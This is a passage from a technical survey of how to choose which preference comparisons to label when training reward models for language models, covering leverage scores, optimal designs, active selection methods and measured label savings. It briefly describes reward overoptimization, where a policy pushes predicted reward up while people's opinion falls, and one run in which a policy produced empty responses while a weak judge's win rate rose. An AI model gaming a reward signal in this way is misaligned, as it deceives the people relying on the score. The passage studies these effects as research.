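For a response from elsewhere, the accuracy of the predicted reward depends on how well the labelled comparisons cover its direction. Let M be the sum of xxᵀ over the labelled comparisons. If the linear model is correct and the labels have independent noise of variance 1, M takes the place of the Fisher information in the earlier variance formula. For a new vector x, the unweighted least-squares fit then gives

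$$\operatorname{Var}(x \cdot \hat\theta) = x^\top M^{-1} x .$$

This is the leverage formula, with the labelled set in the middle and a vector from outside it on either side.

Suppose a developer has 90 labels on length, with difference vector (1, 0), and 10 on harmfulness, with difference vector (0, 1). Then M = diag(90, 10). A new comparison with vector (1, 0) has a variance of 1/90, or 0.011, and a standard error of about 0.11. If a policy produces a response that differs from its alternative by (0, 5), the variance is 25/10 = 2.5 and the standard error is about 1.6. The leverage of a labelled comparison never exceeds 1, but the leverage of a new vector has no upper limit, because doubling the vector quadruples the variance. For choices close to an even split, each label carries a quarter as much information, so the variances become 0.044 and 10.

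### Why maximizing the reward finds the errors

In this example, the prediction errors for a response fixed in advance average to zero. But training moves the policy towards responses with high predicted rewards, and a prediction can be high because the response is good or because the error raises it.

Suppose the true weights in the example are (0.3, 0), and the policy can change its features by any vector of length 5. The best change is (5, 0), which gains 1.5 units of reward. If the estimate of the second weight is one standard error too high, the fitted weights are (0.3, 0.32). The policy then moves by about (3.4, 3.6), for a predicted gain of 2.2 and a true gain of 1.0, which is 0.5 below the best possible. An underestimate of the same size would move the policy the other way along the second feature and produce the same loss. The loss is proportional to the length of the change, so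 it is ten times as large at length 50.

### When the true reward is not linear

More labels would shrink that error, because the linear model in the example is correct. If the linear model is wrong, the best linear fit depends on which comparisons it is fitted to. In the earlier padding example, people liked one extra sentence but disliked ten, and the best weight was about 0.03 per sentence because the two responses differed by only one sentence in 90 percent of the comparisons. A policy trained on that weight writes longer responses. Once the responses differ by ten sentences in 90 percent of the comparisons, the best weight is about −0.04, but the old reward model still gives a higher reward for every extra sentence.

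Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this mechanism to explain *overoptimization*, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses stagnates or falls. They show that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses. Their remedy needs no new labels. It refits the reward model at intervals, giving each labelled pair of responses a and b the weight

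$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)},$$

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of a response, given the prompt, under the starting policy and the current one. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this produced better policies than standard methods.

Chen and Price's theorem also covers the case where labels come from one source and error is measured on another, using the same kind of weight. In the bound, the weight multiplies the leverage, so a few large weights can make K very large. If training makes each of a response's 100 tokens 10 percent more likely, the ratio for that response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. For a pair of such responses, it is about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues reduce such weights by raising them to a power below 1. A power of 0.1 turns 190 million into 6.7, but the fit then no longer targets the new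 policy's responses exactly. Reweighting also cannot supply information about a kind of response that no labelled comparison contains.

### One order of labels for a fixed set of candidates

If the developer knows which responses the policy will choose from, an optimal design can control the leverage of all of them in advance. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) starts with several candidate responses to each prompt and forms every pair within a prompt. Its method, ODPO, computes an approximate D-optimal design, which sets the proportion of labels for each pair. ODPO then collects T labels in those proportions and fits the reward model's weights once. The policy picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward.

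They measure *simple regret*, the reward that the policy loses on its worst prompt. Let a be the features of the best candidate there and â those of the policy's choice. Since the fitted weights score â at least as high as a, the loss satisfies

$$(a - \hat a)\cdot\theta \;\le\; (a - \hat a)\cdot(\theta - \hat\theta) \;\le\; \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_V \,\sqrt{(a-\hat a)^\top V^{-1} (a-\hat a)} ,$$

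where V is M plus a small multiple of the identity and ‖h‖_V means √(hᵀVh). The estimation error ‖θ − θ̂‖_V is at most of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, whichever comparisons have labels. The square root contains the leverage of a pair in the pool, which by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem is at most about d/T under the optimal design. The regret is therefore at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt T}$$

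up to logarithms. Under uniform sampling, the leverage can be as high as K/T, with K now measured on the pool, so the same argument requires K/d times as many labels.

Scheid and colleagues also prove that for any method, some set of candidates leads to a regret of at least order d/√T. Their upper bound has the same rate, but its constant is almost 18,000 times larger, even ignoring logarithmic factors, so the two bounds imply very different numbers of labels. With 768 features, the upper bound stays above 2, the largest possible regret in their setting, until T reaches about 2.2 billion.

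The maximum reward difference is 2 because the weight vector and each response's feature vector are capped at length 1. Under these caps, the model limits how often people agree on a winner to 88 percent. Many pools contain comparisons with higher agreement.

The guarantee covers a policy that picks from the listed candidates, such as one that generates several responses and returns the best-scoring one. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can produce responses outside the list. The theorem allows infinitely many candidates, so in principle the list could include everything the policy might write, but the developer would then have to search that entire set to compute the design. Adding deliberately unusual candidates before choosing comparisons is a more practical way to widen the coverage.

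The developer needs to see all the prompts before choosing which comparisons to label. If prompts arrive one at a time and each allows only one label, Scheid and colleagues show that an adversarial sequence makes every algorithm fail. Suppose only the last prompt offers a choice that involves harmfulness. The algorithm then has to estimate the weight of harmfulness from a single noisy label. A developer with the full list can request many labels for that comparison.

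### Asking where the current fit is least certain

Active preference optimization (APO), the method of Das and colleagues, uses each label to choose the next comparison. It looks at every prompt and pair of candidate responses and picks the difference vector z with the largest value of

$$z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top ,$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons labelled so far and p_s is the current prediction for comparison s. This is a ridge leverage score against the labelled set, adjusted for how uncertain each label was. After every label, APO refits the weights, and its final policy uses the average of all the fits.

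On the thousand-prompt pool where uniform sampling probably misses the odd prompt, this rule labels the odd prompt by the second query, because after one label on an ordinary prompt, no direction is more uncertain than the odd prompt's. Both labels favor the better response with 99.8 percent probability, and when they do, the best-fitting parameter vector of the permitted length is exactly the true θ.

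The general bound on the suboptimality gap, which is the same worst-prompt loss, is of order

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

for a fixed cap on the weights, up to logarithms. Here κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that any allowed weights can give any comparison in the pool. It is 9.5 if reward differences can reach 2, and 405 if they can reach 6, and the number of labels for a given gap grows in proportion. In the thousand-prompt pool κ is about a million, so the bound is useless there even though two labels nearly always suffice. The theorem ensures that the gap closes as labels accumulate, but it doesn't give a realistic budget.

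Scheid and colleagues object that human labelling cannot work one answer at a time. Das and colleagues' practical version labels comparisons in batches and drops the factor p(1 − p) from H, so the labels no longer affect the selection. As long as the features stay frozen, a developer could choose every batch before ordering the first label. But because the scores stay fixed within a batch, a batch may contain several near-copies of the same comparison.

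In a test with GPT-2 on film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5 percent of a 5,000-comparison pool that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 percent. A policy trained with 10 percent chosen by APO beat one trained with the random 40 percent by 60 to 40. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels and always favored the more positive review. Because the labels had no noise to average out, good coverage matters more here than it would with human annotators.

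### Weighting errors by their effect on the policy

Scheid and Das both guard against the worst prompt. If a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, a developer can instead minimize the average loss. Du and colleagues combine their formula ½hᵀGh for the loss from a small error h with the covariance of that error, which is the inverse of the Fisher information I. The expected loss is then about

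$$\tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(G\, I^{-1}) .$$

Suppose all choices in the pool of length and harmfulness comparisons are about equally uncertain, and the standard deviation of harmfulness across the policy's responses is five times that of length. The best design then gives harmfulness 5/6 of the labels. Minimizing the average prediction error on the pool gave it only 9 percent. The two designs differ because harmfulness is rare in the pool but varies a lot in the policy's responses.

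G depends on the policy, which depends on the unknown reward, so Du and colleagues estimate G from earlier feedback. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, their full method reduced average policy loss by 29.1 percent compared with a design that also used G. The gain came from allowing for the biases of language-model judges, so it doesn't measure the benefit of targeting the policy.

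### Generating pairs that match the policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes which responses are available to compare. Its method works with DPO and uses both the current policy and the original model, called the reference. For half of the prompts, it draws both responses from the current policy. For the other half, it draws one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference and one from a version pulled back towards it. It makes both versions by mixing the policy's and the reference's scores for each next token, in proportions set by β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. With β = 0.1, a token that scores 3 under the current policy and 1 under the reference scores 3.2 in the first version and 2.8 in the second.

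The reason for this mixture is clearest in the exact version of the method. Let u be the reward difference that the current policy implies between responses a and b. Once we ignore their order and include the prompt weights in the loss, the pair counts in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,\big(2 + e^{u} + e^{-u}\big) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))} .$$

Relative to ordinary sampling, a pair with u = 3 gets 5.5 times the weight of a pair with u = 0. Labels for clear comparisons carry less information, and the extra weight exactly offsets this when u is the true reward difference. The Fisher information is then proportional to the covariance of the reward's gradients over the policy's own responses, which is Du and colleagues' G up to a constant.

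Estimates are more precise in directions where the policy varies more. Feng and colleagues prove that the policy's loss is of order d/n when the number of labels n is large. Halving the loss then takes twice as many labels, compared with four times as many under the d/√T bounds. The rate is faster because a penalized policy changes smoothly with the weights and its loss is quadratic in their error. The proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a network that can represent the true reward, and it doesn't rule out a better way of generating pairs.

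The reported reduction in labels of over 40 percent comes from an experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B in two rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. All methods shared the first round, because PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling while the policy still equals the reference. In the second round, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40 percent less training, and so about 40 percent fewer labels. If the rounds are equally large, the reduction across both is about 20 percent. A reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and generating each pair took 1.5 times as much computation. At the end of the second round, PILAF also had the best balance of reward and distance from the reference.

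### How many rounds each method needs

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generate behaviors and then select which pairs to label. Their method is for tasks such as robot control, where a developer can only compare behavior that some policy has produced. It draws random reward weights around the current estimate, with more spread in directions that the labels cover poorly, and trains a policy on each draw. It then uses greedy D-optimal design to choose among the resulting pairs of behaviors and sends the chosen pairs for labelling in a batch. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with synthetic preference labels, the method needed far fewer queries than labelling every pair.

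| Method | Source of the comparisons | Assumptions | Rounds of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Price | Draws from a fixed source | Finite K, but nothing about the labels | One |
| Scheid and colleagues | Pairs of listed candidates | Bradley-Terry, linear reward, differences of at most 2 | One |
| Das and colleagues | Pairs of listed candidates | Bradley-Terry, linear reward, capped weights | One per label in theory, batches in practice |
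| Feng and colleagues | The current policy and two variants | Bradley-Terry, reward within the network's reach | At least two to differ from ordinary sampling |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Policies trained on random rewards | Bradley-Terry, linear reward, capped weights | At most order d log T |

With 768 features and 50,000 pairs of unit length, the limit in the last row can exceed 4,000 batches. The contracts Lambert describes, with weekly deliveries, allow about six. That is enough for PILAF, or for repeating Scheid and colleagues' design each week on candidates from the latest policy. Repeating the design would also let the developer recompute features that training has changed, but the one-batch theorem does not apply when the candidate list depends on earlier labels.

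## Measured label savings in language-model reward models

The label bounds in the previous sections are too loose for setting a budget, so only experiments can show how many labels a selection rule saves. In experiments with language models, the savings range from none to a tenfold reduction in labels. These experiments differ in their baselines, the comparisons a rule could choose from, and the source of the labels, which was usually another model.

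### An early test with human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, knew of no earlier attempt to actively select human labels for fine-tuning a language model. Their 417-million-parameter model learned to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. The comparisons came from an existing dataset of 92,858 with human labels, and each selection rule could reveal 4,096 of those labels. For each label, the rule scored 16 random comparisons and selected the one with the best score.

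They tried three rules. Uncertainty sampling picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to one half. The other two use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from the same pretrained network but have different random output layers and train on different random halves of the data. One picks the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most. The other, Thompson sampling, follows the preferences of one randomly chosen member. Over five training runs, no rule was significantly more accurate than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a test set of news summaries.

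This was surprising because an ensemble had saved labels in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks in an earlier project. To find the cause, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true choice probabilities. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, which explains at most 13 percent of the variance. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Uncertainty sampling has a different weakness, since it favors comparisons on which people disagree, and labels for those are mostly noise.

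The test also had little ability to detect a saving. A model trained on the full dataset agreed with the human labels only 61.8 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time, so training on all 92,858 labels added only about 12 points, and the test could easily miss the benefit of a moderately better choice of 4,096. Choosing from groups of 16 comparisons also limits how much any rule can favor rare features. If 1 percent of the pool tests some rare feature, only 15 percent of the groups contain an example, so no rule can raise that feature's share of the labels above 15 percent.

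### Eight rules on last-layer features

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight selection rules in *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of *Reviving The Classics*. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units and a linear output on prompt and response embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models, treated as ground truth, supplied the labels.

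Each round starts with 500 random prompts. Each prompt has ten responses, which form 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 pairs in total. The procedure keeps a random 20,000 of these as candidates. The rule picks between 125 and 1,000 of them, and the small network then retrains on all the labels so far. The test used 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts and measured how well the network ranked the responses and how good its top choice was.

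| Rule | What it favors |
|---|---|
| D-opt | A batch with a large determinant of the Fisher information |
| Past-aware D-opt | The same, counting the labels already collected |
| det(XtX) | A large determinant of XᵀX, whatever the predicted outcomes |
| Entropy | Predicted probabilities closest to one half |
| Maxdiff | The largest predicted differences in reward |
| Coreset | A subset whose fit is close to the fit on the whole pool |
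| BatchBALD | Labels that would reveal most about the parameters of a Bayesian network |

The eighth rule is presumably random selection. Over five seeds, the two D-opt rules did best on both measures and varied least between runs. The paper presents learning curves but doesn't convert them into a number of labels saved.

D-opt and det(XtX) both use the difference vectors from the network's last hidden layer and differ only in the factor p(1 − p), which D-opt includes. D-opt's better results are therefore evidence that the factor helps, as the earlier calculation for long difference vectors suggested.

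The contrast is also close to a test of leverage scores, because det(XtX) ranks comparisons by leverage score when used with the paper's gradient shortcut. So a rule based on ordinary leverage scores did worse than the same rule with Fisher weighting, at least with simulated labels, an unweighted fit and features that change every round.

Smaller batches worked better for the D-opt rules, but there was no clear trend for the other rules. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so frequent updates require little computation, although annotators may have to wait for the next batch. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the width of the network made little difference.

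Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results of every rule in most cases, and entropy sampling gained the most. This is probably because two responses with even odds of being preferred are often near-copies when they answer the same prompt, but seldom when they answer different prompts. The paper acknowledges that cross-prompt comparison assumes a common scale for all responses. A reward model scores responses on such a scale, but a person may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

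### Human choices with a frozen network

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule in a setting close to the linear theory. They used a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to compute the features and trained only a linear output layer. The labels were the human choices in Anthropic's data. They revealed 50 labels per round and averaged the results over 50 random train-test splits.

The greedy rule selects the comparison whose confidence interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. Reward models trained on its selections predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained with five baselines. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up later. Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal selection fell behind because it ignores the labels, but their formula uses the current weight estimate, which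 depends on the labels. Their more general objection, that D-optimal selection keeps choosing comparisons with wide intervals after the winner is clear, explains the result better.

Another baseline was APO, Das and colleagues' rule based on leverage against the labelled set. It also did worse than the greedy rule.

They then used the trained reward models to choose among eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. At three label budgets, responses chosen using the greedy rule's reward models scored higher on average than those chosen using any of the five baselines', but some of the differences were within the margin of error. The advantage was smaller over D-optimal selection and largest over selective sampling, which takes the first comparison whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold. Selective sampling was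 unusually handicapped because every difference vector was the chosen response minus the rejected one. A low bound therefore often meant that the human label contradicted the model, so the rule tended to collect surprising labels, including mistaken ones.

The round-based algorithm was tested only on synthetic data, with 100 comparisons and 15 features. Sixty comparisons had clear winners, and the other 40 had small reward differences and shared one direction apart from the true weights. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm had settled more winners than any baseline. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it spent most of its labels on the shared direction.

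### No consistent gain over random pairs

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues studied online DPO, where the policy trains on labelled pairs of its own latest responses. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's data and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Each run had 625 steps of 64 pairs and used each pair four times, so it needed about 10,000 labels. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels.

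The active rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Over 27 combinations of model, prompts and judge, with three seeds each, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and the active rule in 10. With GPT-5 models as judges, random selection won all six:

| Prompts | Model trained | Judge | Random | Active |
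|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

The percentages show how often the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting point. A cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Three minutes of computation may still be acceptable if people supply the labels, but here the extra time brought no improvement.

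Win rates from weak judges can be misleading. In one run with Gemma-2B, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, even though the judge's win rate had risen above 70 percent. Oh and colleagues therefore also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They suggest that active selection may help prevent such collapses. On harmlessness prompts with one safety reward model, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points on average under random selection and none under the active rule. But on UltraFeedback with the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under the active rule and gained 1.1 under random selection. With only three seeds, a single collapsed run can produce either result.

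### A tenfold gain over offline training

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotators. It scored both responses and sampled the preferred one with the Bradley-Terry probability. The same simulator measured how often the trained policy would beat the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

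| Method | Source of the responses | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest policy, retrained every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | A random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | The two of 16 on which 100 reward estimates disagree most |

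With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the offline method with 200,000 labels. Only part of this gain comes from choosing comparisons, because the move from offline to online training also makes three other changes. The responses come from a better policy, the policy also trains on extra pairs that the reward model ranks without new labels, and a small constant added to the training signal prevents a collapse that affected earlier online methods.

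The online and information-directed methods differ almost entirely in how they choose pairs. (The information-directed method also uses a small network as the reward model's output layer, but this change alone did not help the other methods.) The report calls the gains from online learning and from choosing pairs enormous and plots a curve for each method, but it doesn't give a separate factor for either gain. The two factors multiply to give the total saving. If the online method needed 50,000 labels to match the same offline result, for example, online learning would account for a factor of 4 and choosing pairs for a factor of 2.5.

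An example from the report shows how the choice of pair can matter. The model produced 16 answers when asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label for that pair would be almost useless. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection from a single policy will produce many pairs like the first.

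The method for estimating disagreement also differs from Gleave and Irving's. Each of the 100 estimates is the sum of the outputs of a fixed random network and a small trained one, so the estimates can't all become identical. Together, these networks add less than 5 percent to the number of parameters.

The tenfold figure depends on frequent updates. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, far more than commercial contracts with weekly deliveries allow. The periodic method is more realistic for such contracts, but at 20,000 labels its first batch is still incomplete, so it is the same as the offline method. A developer who can't update the policy every few minutes should therefore expect less than a tenfold gain.

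The report also extrapolates from fitted curves to project a 1,000-fold gain, in which one million labels would match one billion offline. The largest offline run had 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million, the exponent of the information-directed curve must be about 2.2 times that of the offline curve. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230-fold.

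### Large differences in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) widened the choice of responses by collecting answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from 30 open models, ranging from weak to strong. They selected one pair per prompt. A language model scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs, once as a reward model and separately as a policy with DPO.

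The table shows the improvement over the starting model with each selection rule. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks, and the last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and below 0.02 in the last column as noise.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
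| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS: two answers that may be the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS: one likely good, one likely bad | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin: best and worst after judging all | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen: a 32B model's answer over a 0.6B model's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

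With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. That is at least a sixfold saving in labels, but it is weak evidence that well-chosen labels are worth paying for, because DeltaQwen did slightly better with no labels. DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's answer is the better one. Much of the benefit in DPO comes from pairing a strong answer with a weak one.

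The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, about one third fewer. InfoMax, the rule closest to pure information gathering, beat random selection by 0.019, slightly too little to distinguish from noise. DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection, probably because its pairs always come from the same two models and so cover few kinds of difference.

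These results fit the earlier calculation, in which the most informative comparison along one direction was a fairly clear win rather than one with even odds. DeltaUCB favors pairs whose gap could be large given the current uncertainty, so it tends to avoid pairs of nearly identical answers while still exploring. DTS often compares two strong answers, which helps find the best answer but gives a reward model few examples of bad ones.

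The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB also appeared with three other sets of prompts and two alternatives to DPO. But on one dataset, which its creators had curated for reward modelling, the original pairs trained better reward models than the newly selected ones. The method requires 30 answers per prompt, so it saves money only when labels cost much more than generating text.

### Why the results differ

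The tenfold gain and the null result were measured against different baselines. Asghari and colleagues compare their full method with offline training, while Oh and colleagues use online training for both random and active selection, so both of Oh's methods already benefit from fresh responses. The comparable figure in the DeepMind experiment is the gap between its online and information-directed methods, which is smaller than tenfold.

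The selection rules also favor opposite kinds of pairs. Oh and colleagues pick pairs with the largest predicted difference, where the model is already confident, while Asghari and colleagues pick pairs for which plausible reward models make different predictions. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the predicted-difference rule performed worse than D-opt. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, so their result doesn't show that information-based selection fails.

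But choosing pairs with a large predicted quality gap did help DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so the candidate pool must also matter. The responses there came from 30 models of very different strength, so a large predicted gap usually reflected a real difference in quality. When all responses come from one policy, the real differences are smaller, and the largest predicted gap is more likely to be a prediction error.

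| Experiment | What a rule could choose from | Labels from | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 existing comparisons per label | People | No significant gain |
| Shen and colleagues | 20 to 160 candidates per label | Reward models | D-opt better |
| Zhao and Jun | All unlabelled comparisons in the pool | People | Greedy rule better |
| Oh and colleagues | Responses from one policy | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
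| Asghari and colleagues | 120 pairs per prompt, from one policy | A reward model | Better, by part of a tenfold gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 435 pairs per prompt, from 30 models | A language model | A third fewer labels for reward models, at least six times fewer for DPO |

Gains were more common when a selection rule had many candidate pairs to choose from for each label, although the experiments differ in too many ways to show that this was the cause. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares selection strategies at different label budgets and finds that random pairs do worse than adaptive ones when labels are scarce. With enough labels, random selection eventually covers the same directions as adaptive selection.

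Most of the positive results use simulated annotators, including those of Feng and colleagues, who generated better pairs instead of selecting them. A simulated annotator has one consistent set of preferences, which fits the assumptions behind active selection better than a group of people does. The two experiments with human labels gave conflicting results, but they also used different models. Zhao and Jun kept the network frozen, so they could calculate the uncertainty of each prediction with a formula. Gleave and Irving trained every layer and had to estimate uncertainty from an ensemble that proved unreliable. Liu and colleagues make the related point that optimal designs for preference data often rely on a local approximation to the reward model.

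### Tests of leverage and Lewis sampling

No one appears to have published an experiment, with human or simulated labels, that samples preference comparisons using leverage-score or Lewis-weight probabilities, fits a reward model with the matching weights and counts the labels saved. The closest tests are of the det(XtX) rule of Shen and colleagues and the APO baseline of Zhao and Jun. In both, a rule that took more account of the likely winner did better, but neither paper reports how many labels the leverage-based rule saved over uniform sampling.

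The nearest evidence on Lewis weights comes from ordinary classification and regression. *One-shot Active Learning Based on Lewis Weight Sampling for Multiple Deep Models* (2024) presents a method that chooses a single set of examples to label for many networks. The method computes a Lewis weight for each example from each network's features, then samples examples in proportion to their largest weight. An example with a high weight for only one network therefore still has a good chance of being selected. The tests covered 11 benchmarks and 50 networks.

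The leverage scores from different networks were strongly correlated, which suggests that labels chosen with one network's features could remain useful for its successor. The earlier experiment with two copies of Gemma-2B suggests that preference data may behave differently, but it trained policies and did not compare leverage scores.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* studies the same setting as leverage sampling, in which a developer chooses pairs from a fixed pool and submits them all for labeling before seeing any feedback. But its criterion for choosing pairs targets the final policy, so it doesn't test leverage scores either.

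A direct test could use the 92,858 human labels already in the Reddit dataset that Gleave and Irving used, so it would not need new annotators. An experimenter could hide these labels and reveal each one when a method selects its comparison. With a frozen network, the experimenter could first compute the leverage scores of all the difference vectors and check whether they are uneven enough to make a label saving possible. Comparing weighted and unweighted fits on the same sample would separate the effect of choosing different comparisons from any loss of accuracy caused by reweighting them.
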